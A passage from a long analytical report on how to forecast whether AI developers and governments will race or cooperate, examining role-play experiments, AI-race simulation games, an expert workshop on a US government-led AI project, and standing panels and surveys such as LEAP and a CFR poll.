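| The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, 1946 | The technology was new and powerful, and trust was low | The parties were governments, and only one had the bomb | 3 | C |

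The nuclear operators have the highest rating, so the forecast is B. If the expert had given the naval treaty a 7 instead of a 4, the forecast would have been A.

To get a probability, a planner could divide each outcome's ratings by the total, which gives a binding limit a 4/18, or 22%, chance. Raising the naval treaty's rating to 7 makes it 7/21, or 33%. Matching cases to outcomes correctly matters even more. The biologists accepted a shared limit, but it was voluntary and carried no penalty, so it counts as B under this question's resolution criteria. An expert who overlooked the criteria and marked it as A would raise the chance of a binding limit to 9/18, or 50%.

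The list is another weak point, because treaties are easier to remember than failed talks. Adding three more failed negotiations, each rated 3, would cut the 22% to 4/27, or 15%. These shares therefore show what a forecast depends on, but they are not tested probabilities.

It would also be hard to find the kind of expert who did best in the experiment. Anyone who helped set up the nuclear safety body in 1979 is probably long retired, and nobody alive negotiated the naval treaty. Organisers might do better to recruit people who have negotiated industry standards or arms-control agreements more recently, and let them supply their own cases.

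### How far the results carry over

All eight conflicts were over when Green tested the methods. For six of them, the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions afterwards, so they could make sure that it included the real one. A panel forecasting what AI developers will do can't be sure of that. A list written in early 2026 might have included "binding limit", "joint standards body" and "no agreement", but not a White House accord that the companies signed but no court can enforce. Hindsight may also have influenced which facts went into the descriptions. Every method used much the same material, so comparing them is reasonably fair, but all the scores may be higher than they would be for an unresolved dispute.

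Green asked five people to rate how well each listed option matched what had happened. For three of the eight conflicts, most of the raters thought that no option was a complete match. One said of the nurses' settlement that "a compromise is a subtle thing". An agreement between AI developers could easily be as hard to classify.

Most of the conflicts also depended on one decision by a few people who were already in dispute. A binding limit would take a series of decisions by companies, regulators and perhaps Congress over a year or more, and any one of those decisions could end the process. Simulated interaction is probably better suited to predicting a single step, such as whether the companies would accept a particular draft.

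A more basic difficulty is that the experiments scored choices, not probabilities. Someone who thinks an outcome is 51% likely gets the same mark as someone who is certain of it. One game theorist did give probabilities for the artists' sit-in, and gave the actual decision a probability of zero. Being right 62% of the time on lists of three to six options also shows little about forecasting rare events. Someone who predicts every year that there will be no binding limit has been right every time so far without any skill, but a ministry needs to know whether the chance of a limit is 5% or 40%.

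Organisers could turn role-plays into probabilities by calculating the share of groups that reach each decision. Armstrong describes a royalty negotiation between a publisher and a society of forecasters that ended with the contract being cancelled. Only 12% of unaided forecasts were for cancellation, but 42% of role-playing groups reached that outcome. Picking the most common outcome would still have given the wrong forecast, but a 42% chance of cancellation was a useful warning.

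The counts would be rough unless there were many groups. If two out of ten groups agreed to a binding limit, the share in a very large number of groups could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. If none did, it could still be as high as about 26%. These ranges cover only the uncertainty about what role-players would do. Nobody has checked whether agreements happen about 20% of the time in reality when 20% of role-playing groups reach one.

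A trial would not be expensive. With one player for each of five developers and one for the government, ten groups would need 60 people. Green estimated that writing a good description takes about 40 hours of expert time, and that a group of six students costs about as much as one more hour. A trial with ten groups, including the description, would therefore cost the equivalent of about 50 hours. For the equivalent of another ten hours, the organisers could have ten more groups play a version in which the US government has already provided legal cover, and see how much difference it makes. The two versions should otherwise use the same description, and the organisers should fix the list of outcomes before the first group meets.

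Planners may not believe the results. Green describes a New Zealand electricity company that had its executives role-play their competitors in a newly opened market. The executives ignored the forecast because it differed so much from how they thought companies would and should behave, but a manager there said it turned out to be right.

### Games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about AI developers. Avin and colleagues, who designed it, cite Green and Armstrong's research as evidence that role-play can forecast decisions. But the game differs from simulated interaction because its main purpose is to teach, it covers many years instead of one dispute, and there is no known outcome to compare it with.

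In the usual version, two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and divides its research capacity between projects. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, often using dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

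*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024. A colleague who had not run any of the games led a structured elicitation of their views. Each facilitator first wrote answers to three questions separately, including one about recurring storylines. They then grouped all the answers and discussed them together. They did not estimate any probabilities.

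The games usually led to races, and when research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own work. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

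Where companies did cooperate, it was usually because a government had nationalised them or formed a partnership with them. This often meant cooperation within one country and a race with the other. In an earlier version of the game, Avin and colleagues found that players reached agreements more easily if they started cooperating early, were inclined to cooperate, or saw a common threat, for example after a major accident.

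This evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests. The three facilitators had helped to design the game, ran it themselves and co-wrote the paper. They also compared notes over the years, so their accounts are not independent. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games, and accounts of the rest rely on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

### Why 43 games are not 43 observations of the world

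The number of games that end in a lasting agreement depends on rules that the designers chose, so an agreement in four of the 43 games, for example, would not mean that the real-world chance of one is about 9%. Avin and colleagues limited the supply of research talent partly to create competition, and they sped up technological progress, which leaves less time to build trust. Each team in the game also knows what it needs to do to win.

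The rule about breaking agreements shows how much this can matter. After a treaty, the facilitator may ask every team in secret whether it will comply or defect. If each of four teams independently has an 80% chance of complying, the treaty survives with a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the facilitator asks again on the next turn and the chances are the same, the probability that the treaty survives both turns is 17%. Asking a second time therefore more than halves the treaty's chance of lasting, even though nothing about the players or the real world has changed. Playing 430 games instead of 43 would show more precisely how often treaties survive under these rules, but not whether the rules are realistic.

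The players were not typical decision-makers either. At least 39 of the games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance, which should make the play more realistic. But most players lived in Europe or North America, and many were already interested in the risks of AI. They had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. The facilitators also noticed that even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

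In 2026, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, while no team in the games chose a similar delay. The comparison is loose, because Astra was one model in a series, and the teams were deciding about a technology that could win them the game. Still, a forecaster who had treated frequencies in the games as real-world probabilities would have put the chance of any such delay close to zero.

The games are more useful for finding questions than for answering them. If players keep breaking treaties in secret, a panel should ask how likely inspectors are to detect a hidden training run. If players reach agreements more easily after an accident, the panel should estimate the chance of a binding limit with and without an accident.

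Simpler games can measure how players react to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. The researchers attribute unsafe choices partly to this response, and partly to early habits and the fear of falling behind, and conclude that a taste for risk alone can't explain them. Companies answer to boards, customers and regulators, so they may react less strongly than people in a game. A panel could estimate companies' reactions directly by forecasting how likely one developer is to loosen a safety commitment within six months if a rival does so first, and how likely if no rival does.

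## A structured workshop on a government-led AI project

In the Intelligence Rising games, companies that cooperated usually did so because a government had nationalised or partnered with them. Whether real AI developers cooperate may therefore depend partly on what governments do. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked a workshop panel how likely the US government is to lead the development of advanced AI. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) describes the workshop and its results.

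Earlier predictions differed widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, while forecasters on Metaculus gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI". None of these predictions came from a structured procedure. The institute used one, the IDEA protocol, with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, who met online for three hours.

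The panel considered an AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, and assumed that someone in the United States would build the first one by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build it. They gave a 14% chance to a government-led consortium of several laboratories, the outcome closest to cooperation.

### What counts as government-led

Anderson-Samways and Delaney call the system AIR-10. The tenfold speed-up applies to research on algorithms and new model designs, not to building chips or running large training runs. In principle, organisers could test for this speed-up by randomly assigning research teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 or for one week with the new system. Judges would compare the results without knowing which team produced which. If nobody runs such a test, a panel of AI experts has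 to decide whether a system qualifies.

A project is government-led only if the government decides whether and when training starts and stops, and also acquires the finished model so that it can choose how to use it. A project doesn't count if the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but the company keeps the finished model. It also doesn't count if a law makes companies hand over copies of militarily important models but the government has no say over training.

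These strict rules make the question easier to settle, but they leave out some likely kinds of government involvement. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it, once officials realised how important it was.

The organisers also divided government-led projects into five scenarios.

| Scenario | Definition | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
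| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories in one project | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company voluntarily builds the system under a government contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory runs the project from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalisation | A company starts the project and a government laboratory takes it over and finishes it | 4% |
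| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% |

The scenarios don't overlap, and together they cover every kind of government-led project, so each person's five probabilities should add up to their overall forecast. The totals matched exactly for seven participants, were one percentage point out for three, and were eight points out for one. Any organiser can use this easy check to find out whether people have understood the questions.

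Forecasters gave a government-led project an average probability of 28%, and experts gave it 40%. Participants also gave 90% intervals, which on average ran from 11% to 61%. The organisers asked them to imagine an ideal forecaster with all the available information and perfect judgement, and to use the interval to estimate where that person's probability would fall. Participants practised by guessing the range of existing Metaculus forecasts, such as the chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2026. They could check those guesses, but not their intervals for AIR-10, because the ideal forecaster is imaginary.

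### Would rival companies join a consortium?

The most common argument for a consortium was that the government would not want to pick a winner. Four participants expected the government to draw on expertise from across the private sector instead. Two noted that consortia had been among the most common forms of past government-led projects. One pointed out that most of the other scenarios would need Congress to approve enormous spending, whereas a consortium might need only coordination. Another cited OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that comes close to AGI first.

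On the other side, two participants thought rivalry between companies would make it hard for them to work together effectively. Two thought the current administration would be less inclined to organise a large public-private collaboration, and one said a consortium would be especially complicated to set up if AIR-10 arrived soon.

The arguments in favour give better reasons for a government to prefer a consortium than for companies to agree to one. OpenAI's promise covers only one company, and nobody has tested it. But companies might join a consortium for some of the reasons participants gave for accepting a government contract, such as wanting funding or legal protection, or fearing harsher measures if they refused. Safety-minded companies might also join to gain a say over the speed of development.

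Two participants gave the consortium a higher probability because its definition was so broad. Any two laboratories count, whether public or private, so two national laboratories could form a consortium while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept racing each other. A secret consortium would also count, although outsiders couldn't verify that its members were pooling their work. Cooperation between companies without government leadership, however, would fall within the remaining 66%. The 14% could therefore be higher or lower than the chance that AI developers will cooperate.

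A consortium might also speed up the race with China. Three participants said a government-led project would become more likely if China seemed to be catching up with or overtaking the United States. American companies that joined forces to stay ahead of China would have little reason to accept a limit on training.

### Choosing and weighting the reference classes

After the participants made their first forecasts, the organisers showed them data on 35 past American innovations, sorted into five reference classes.

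| Reference class | How AIR-10 might resemble it | Share that were government-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | It would affect many industries | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | It is difficult and the pay-off is uncertain | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | It has both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects, costing over 0.1% of US GDP | It may be extremely expensive | 78% |
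| Past AI developments | It comes from the same field | 23% |

AIR-10 plausibly belongs to all five classes, so someone has to judge how much weight to give each one. The unweighted average is 52%, but relying on a single class could give an estimate as low as 23% or as high as 78%.

| Weights on the reference classes | Chance of a government-led project |
|---|---|
| Past AI developments only | 23% |
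| Equal weights, without megaprojects and dual-use technologies | 42% |
| Equal weights, without megaprojects | 46% |
| Double weight for past AI developments | 47% |
| Equal weights for all five | 52% |
| Equal weights, without past AI developments | 60% |
| Megaprojects only | 78% |

The organisers also gave participants an interactive tool, which produced 59% with equal weights and a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. The tool uses a regression rather than an average of the five percentages. The regression estimates how much each feature, such as high cost, raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, then predicts that chance for a technology with all five features. Its result differs from the plain average by seven points, even though both methods use the same cases and treat the classes equally.

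If every class deserves between half and double some standard weight, the average must lie between about 41% and 62%, which is above the panel's 34%. An average of 34% would require giving past AI developments about 70% of the weight and splitting the rest equally among the other four classes. Participants evidently relied on more than the historical frequencies. Four expected the government to let private companies keep the lead, for example because it lacks its own expertise, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before the government had a plan.

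Such reasons can justify a forecast below the historical average, but forecasters could easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose someone gives extra weight to past AI developments because companies know more about AI than the government does. That person should not then lower the forecast again because the government lacks expertise.

The percentages also rest on few cases. For example, the 78% for megaprojects could come from seven government-led projects out of nine, and reclassifying one of the seven would reduce it to 67%. Some cases, such as the atomic bomb, could fit several classes, so averaging the classes could count them more than once. One participant observed that government-led projects had become rarer since the Cold War, so a list of recent cases would probably give lower percentages.

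Commentators disagree about which cases are relevant. Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. Coral prefers the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*. Anderson-Samways and Delaney left that project out because it was not purely American. Their rule suits a question about the US government, but it excludes examples of countries working together, so the data can't help a planner who wants to know whether the United States would cooperate with China.

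A nuclear analogy may help to predict what officials will do if they believe it, even if it is a poor guide to AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme of AI for science. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025, Federal Register), compared the effort required to the Manhattan Project.

### Weighting the people and changing the formula

Changing the weights on the two groups of participants makes much less difference. If everyone within a group counts equally and the experts have a share *w* of the total weight, the forecast is 28 + 12*w* percent, so it stays between 28% and 40%. Moving a tenth of the weight from forecasters to experts adds 1.2 points to the forecast, whereas moving a tenth from past AI developments to megaprojects adds 5.5 points to the historical average.

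The panel's forecast is still open to dispute over weights. Participants gave quite different probabilities, so weighting one person heavily could move the result outside the range of 28% to 40%. The organisers' choice of reference classes also influenced the answers. Eight of the eleven participants raised their overall forecast because of the data, and nobody knows what they would have forecast if they had seen only past AI developments.

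For the main results, Anderson-Samways and Delaney used a simple average of the participants' best estimates, and they averaged the two ends of the intervals in the same way. They then tried three alternatives:

- A beta regression, which suits numbers between 0 and 1, used only the best estimates. It ignored participants' own intervals and calculated the uncertainty from how much people disagreed.
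- A second method fitted a flexible curve, called a metalog distribution, to each person's best estimate and interval, and then averaged the curves.
- A Bayesian hierarchical model started from a flat prior, which treats all probabilities as equally plausible before seeing any answers. With only 11 participants, this pulled the results towards 50%.

None of these methods changed the results dramatically, which suggests that the forecast does not depend heavily on the choice of formula. But all three used answers from the same 11 people, who had seen the same questions and historical cases. The check therefore does not show whether a different panel or different reference classes would have produced another forecast.

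### Why the discussion changed so little

Participants could revise their answers at any point, but their final forecasts were close to their first ones. The first forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in the final ones (an R-squared of 0.9).

Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that the revisions were fairly small on average. This is better evidence that the workshop changed few minds than the R-squared of 0.9, because R-squared can be high even when everyone changes their answer. If every participant had added ten points after seeing the data, the first answers would have predicted the final ones perfectly and R-squared would have been 1.

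It's also hard to say what caused the revisions, because participants saw each other's forecasts at about the same time as the historical data. The organisers could separate the two influences only by reading written comments. To find out which one matters, an organiser could show half the panel the historical data first and the other half the forecasts first.

The participants did not become more certain either. Their average interval was 48.9 percentage points wide at the start and 50.1 at the end. The two people with the lowest final forecasts became much less certain, as their intervals widened from 2–16% to 0–35% and from 0–25% to 1–40%. Their best estimates remained low, but the workshop may still have been useful in their case, because a planner should know that even the strongest sceptics could imagine a probability of 35% or 40%.

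Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the disagreement is hard to resolve and that policymakers should prepare for both government-led and private development. The disagreement may also have persisted because the workshop was too short. In three hours, the participants had training, clarified the definitions, and gave three numbers for each of seven questions. A longer discussion might have brought the groups closer, although the reef study found only small gains from a second round.

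### What the condition does to the answer

Forecasters answering a conditional question estimate how likely one event is if another happens. The workshop's condition was that someone in the United States builds the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035. Anderson-Samways and Delaney chose that date because forecasts about the near future are more useful to today's policymakers, and because politics and technology are less likely to have changed beyond recognition. If nobody builds AIR-10 by then, or if another country builds it first, the forecasts cannot be scored.

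Quoting the panel's 34% without its condition overstates the forecast. To get the overall chance that the US government will lead such a project, a planner has to multiply the 34% by the probability of the condition. If the condition has a 50% chance, the 34% becomes 17% and the consortium's 14% becomes 7%. If it has an 80% chance, they become about 27% and 11%.

The condition also combines early and late arrivals of AIR-10, which could have very different chances of government leadership. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance of a government-led project if AIR-10 arrives by 2028 and 45% if it arrives later. With a 37% chance of an early arrival, the overall forecast is 34%. If the chance of an early arrival rises to 80%, the forecast falls to 21%, even though the estimates for the two periods haven't changed. Organisers could avoid this by asking about each period separately.

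People can also overlook a condition in a question. The organisers asked how likely the military or the intelligence agencies would be to control a government-led project if there was one. Several participants at first missed the "if", so their early answers were invalid. For example, someone who agreed with the panel that a government-led project had a 34% chance, and who thought military or intelligence control of such a project had a 46% chance, should answer 46%. If they overlooked the condition, they would multiply the two and answer 16%. The final average was 46%, with experts averaging 53% and forecasters 40%.

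Conditional forecasts don't necessarily show what an action would cause, either. In the earlier example, the chance of a binding limit was 3% without legal cover from Washington and 40% with it. Part of that gap might arise because Washington is more likely to provide legal cover when the companies are already close to an agreement. A ministry that lobbied for legal cover before the companies were interested might therefore raise the chance by much less than 37 points. The organisers could ask the panel how the chance would change if Washington provided cover next month for reasons unrelated to how close the companies were to an agreement.

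### A small panel that the organisers invited

The organisers listed 82 possible participants, partly from their own professional networks, and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. That is a reasonable number for IDEA, but the 15 who did not attend and people outside the organisers' networks might have answered differently.

With only 11 people, the 12-point gap between the experts' 40% and the forecasters' 28% could be due to chance. Suppose answers within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, so that a typical answer is roughly 20 points from the group's average. The difference between the averages of a group of five and a group of six would then have a standard error of about 12 points, the same size as the gap.

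The gap, if it is real, might arise because the experts knew more about what the government can do, or because they overestimated the importance of institutions they know well. The experts had worked for the Department of Defense, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and other public bodies, and for the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies. The forecasters had better forecasting records but were less likely to know how officials start a large project.

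No one has shown that such panels are accurate over ten years, either. Anderson-Samways and Delaney found two studies suggesting that Delphi can work over decades and one suggesting that superforecasters can be accurate over long periods. The superforecaster study covered things that change slowly, unlike a sudden government decision to take over AI development. They therefore warn that the true range of uncertainty could be even wider than 11% to 61%.

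### What the government has done since

Since the workshop, the US government has become much more involved with AI developers, but it has not taken control of training a leading model. The nearest thing to the panel's consortium is part of the Genesis Mission. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among the organisations that signed agreements with the Energy Department in December 2025, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*. By July 2026, the Genesis Mission Consortium included 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations, along with all 17 of the department's national laboratories (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Partners had committed more than $800 million in support, including computing power and access to AI models. FedScoop quoted a department official as saying the consortium was "led by us".

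This is evidence against the argument that the administration would be reluctant to organise a large public-private collaboration, but much weaker evidence that rivals would build AIR-10 together. The mission trains models for scientific fields such as fusion and biotechnology, while the companies still develop their own leading models and decide when to train them. A company can contribute computing power to such a programme without slowing down or sharing its most valuable research.

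The government has also put pressure on individual companies. Early in 2026, according to a Fortune article summarised by SoylentNews, the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which can force businesses to accept government contracts. In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily take its leading model, Fable 5, offline (discussed in *The Moonshot*, Leicht 2026). These events make the panel's 3% for legal compulsion look rather low. But shutting down a finished model is different from directing its training, and the government did not acquire the model.

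An executive order from the same month encourages developers to give the government early access to their models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, called it a marked change from President Trump's largely hands-off approach. However, access is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the government gets access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. At the signing of the White House accord in September, Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). That fits the view of the four participants who expected the government to leave the lead to private companies.

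Government ownership is another possible route. The Trump administration holds stakes in 41 businesses, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump has said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic too, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government's stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel came without a board seat, so a similar deal with OpenAI or Anthropic would give it no control over training. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation begins with measures such as stakes and export controls and has therefore already begun, though it has not begun under the workshop's definition.

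Together, these events are a reason to lower the 34% slightly. The government has shown that it is willing to intervene, but it has repeatedly done so without taking over development, and it now has less time to set up a project before AIR-10 might arrive. Public forecasts have hardly moved. In Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), the community put the chance that this group will be part of a government project at 10% in October 2024 and, on a listing from July 2026, at 11%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the panel's 34%, because the Metaculus question is about AGI rather than AIR-10 and doesn't assume that an American project develops it first, or that anyone does so by 2035.

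## Surveys, standing panels and public forecasts about rivalry and agreement

The 34% forecast in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* came from 11 people. Larger groups have answered questions about rivalry and agreement over AI in surveys, on standing panels and on public forecasting sites. But most of these questions are about governments rather than AI developers, and several of the published numbers could be mistaken for probabilities.

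### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel, meaning the same people keep answering new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has run it since June 2025 and plans to continue until 2028. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to check, a problem LEAP is meant to address.

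According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts on the LEAP panel are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly set of questions is called a wave, and panellists explain their forecasts in writing. Not everyone answers every wave, and the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts.

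Only 20 of the experts, about 6%, work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so bias in their answers can't move the overall median much. The institute also compared its four groups of experts in pairs on each question and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. These results should partly reassure organisers who worry about biased employees. But the questions were about how fast AI would progress, and employees have more reason to slant their answers when asked whether their company will keep a promise.

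Researchers can also ask a standing panel the same question twice. In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first wave, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had in the first wave. If the two results had come from separate surveys, the change might only have meant that different people answered.

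### The restriction that did not count

LEAP's Wave 9, which covered security and geopolitics, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, which bears directly on whether developers can slow down. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. If no government has acted by 2028, the expert figures imply a one-in-three chance that one will by 2030, because 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points fall in those two years.

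Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that models had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments have less need to act if companies hold back voluntarily. A panel on AI developers could explore this disagreement by forecasting the chance of a restriction with and without another voluntary delay.

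On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued its export-control directive against Anthropic, suspending access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. The institute decided that this did not count because the question was about restricting a model's release, and Anthropic had already released both models.

The decision follows the question's wording. But a ministry might have used the forecast to judge whether Washington would ever stop a company from offering a powerful model. That happened within days, while the panel's question was still open.

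Other words in the question could also have been hard to judge. On 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the administration was still debating how best to release the two models because of safety and national security concerns. A judge would have had to decide whether that mix of concerns counts as "safety grounds". Without the word "initial", a judge would also have had to decide whether putting a suspended model back on sale is a release. In a later case that did concern an initial release, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This was a request rather than an order, but OpenAI may have seen little difference, since a rival had just lost its best models.

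Organisers can guard against asking too narrow a question by asking a broad one alongside it. The broad version might cover any order or formal request that keeps a model from some of its users, before or after release, for safety or security reasons. If panellists give 50% to the narrow version and 90% to the broad one, a planner can see that they expect governments to intervene but are unsure how.

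The directive could justify either raising or lowering the 50% forecast. It showed that a government was willing to act against a leading developer, which is a reason to raise the forecast. It also showed that a government can act after release, which makes a restriction before release less necessary. LEAP could ask its experts the question again to learn which argument they find stronger.

### How many developers, and under whose rules?

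The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Respondents described the world they expected in 2035 using two sliders, each running from 0 to 100.

The first slider ran from 0, meaning that only two or three actors could build the most advanced AI, to 100, meaning that dozens could. Respondents split into two camps, with 46% on the concentrated side and 54% on the other. Only a tenth answered between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal suggest in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that one camp expects progress to keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects new methods to make advanced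 AI cheap.

The number of developers strongly affects the chance of cooperation. Suppose a limit works only if every developer accepts it, and each independently has a 90% chance of accepting. The chance that all accept is 73% (0.9³) with three developers, but 8% with 24. An expert who expects there to be many developers may therefore think cooperation is unlikely without having a low opinion of the companies.

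The second slider ran from common rules with enforcement in all major countries to a separate, competing framework in each. Brandt and Segal reversed the scale for publication, so a high score means coherent rules. The median was 29 and the mean 32, and more than 80% of respondents scored below 50. The question was about states, and companies could behave differently. Five American companies could agree on a training limit while the United States, the European Union and China kept different laws, and companies could race under a single set of international rules that covered only testing.

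CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and a global network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey is a poor guide to what Chinese experts expect. While 73% rated themselves as at least familiar with international relations, only 39% said the same about AI technology. Forty-one percent were 65 or older.

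Answers on the first slider differed greatly by age. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% forecast concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or older. The three groups had 65, 64 and 95 members, and weighting them by size gives the published 46%. If half the respondents had been aged 35 to 49 and a quarter had come from each of the older groups, the result would have been 0.5 × 61 + 0.25 × 53 + 0.25 × 32, or about 52%. With the same forecasts within each age group, the headline would then have been that most experts expect AI to stay with a few actors, instead of that most expect it to spread to many. Brandt and Segal do not claim that their sample is statistically representative.

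### Why a rating is not a probability

The median answer, 29, can reflect very different expectations. One respondent might choose it because they are certain that countries will agree on a few things and differ on most. Another might choose it because they see a 29% chance of full agreement and a 71% chance of none. A planner can't tell these answers apart, and so can't safely read the median as a 29% chance of coherent rules.

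CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, also asked how likely it is that, by 2035, a multilateral treaty will be in force that places legally binding obligations on the development or deployment of the most advanced AI, with verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting. That wording is nearly precise enough to serve as resolution criteria, but respondents answered on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One person's "unlikely" may mean 5% and another's 35%, so nobody will be able to calculate a Brier score in 2035. Asking for percentages would have made the answers scorable and taken respondents only a few more seconds.

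In 2022, researchers asked experts to rate possible conditions for AI's future, including a race and cooperation, for plausibility and impact. The plausibility ratings are difficult to use as probabilities. If experts give a race 4 out of 5 and cooperation 2 out of 5, they consider a race more plausible, but not necessarily twice as likely. Both ratings could be high, because they don't have to add up to a fixed total, and a planner can't compare either one with a probability threshold such as 20%.

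*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected both severity ratings and probabilities of catastrophe from 272 experts, in a three-round Delphi survey in late 2025. The experts judged 24 risks, assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as usual. One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its mean severity was 3.49 out of 5, the same as for AI with dangerous capabilities. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). Two risks can have the same mean severity but different chances of catastrophe if one has more of its probability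 on both the mildest and the most severe outcomes.

The 16.6% is the probability of a catastrophe caused by racing, so it combines the chance that developers race with the chance that a race ends in catastrophe. The experts could have reached it by treating a race as certain and giving it a 16.6% chance of ending in catastrophe, or by giving a race a 50% chance of happening and about a 33% chance of ending that way. A planner therefore can't work out from the published figure how likely developers are to compete.

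It does suggest that the experts thought racing could be made safer. When they assumed that organisations would take practical precautions, only five risks, not including competitive dynamics, kept a chance of catastrophe above 10%. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, so the figure for competitive dynamics must have fallen to between 5% and 10%.

Asking about each risk separately may have pushed all these numbers up, because people tend to give a higher total when they judge the parts of a danger separately than when they judge it as a whole. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 89%. The risks overlap heavily, as Saeri and colleagues say of some of them, so the experts probably believed the total was much lower, but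 it could not be below the 21.5% they gave to dangerous capabilities alone.

LEAP's experts, by contrast, answered a single question in Wave 9 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happened, even odds that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about 31% by 2035. This event could be far less deadly than the one in the Delphi study, and the forecast allows several more years for it to happen. The comparison is rough because the Delphi experts also counted harms such as the collapse of democratic institutions. Still, organisers who want a probability of racing, or of harm from it, should ask for the total before asking about the parts.

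### Forecasting the panel instead of the event

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. It asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened, and the average answer was 23%. The institute at first reported this as the chance experts gave the rapid scenario, but corrected its reports after readers pointed out the mistake.

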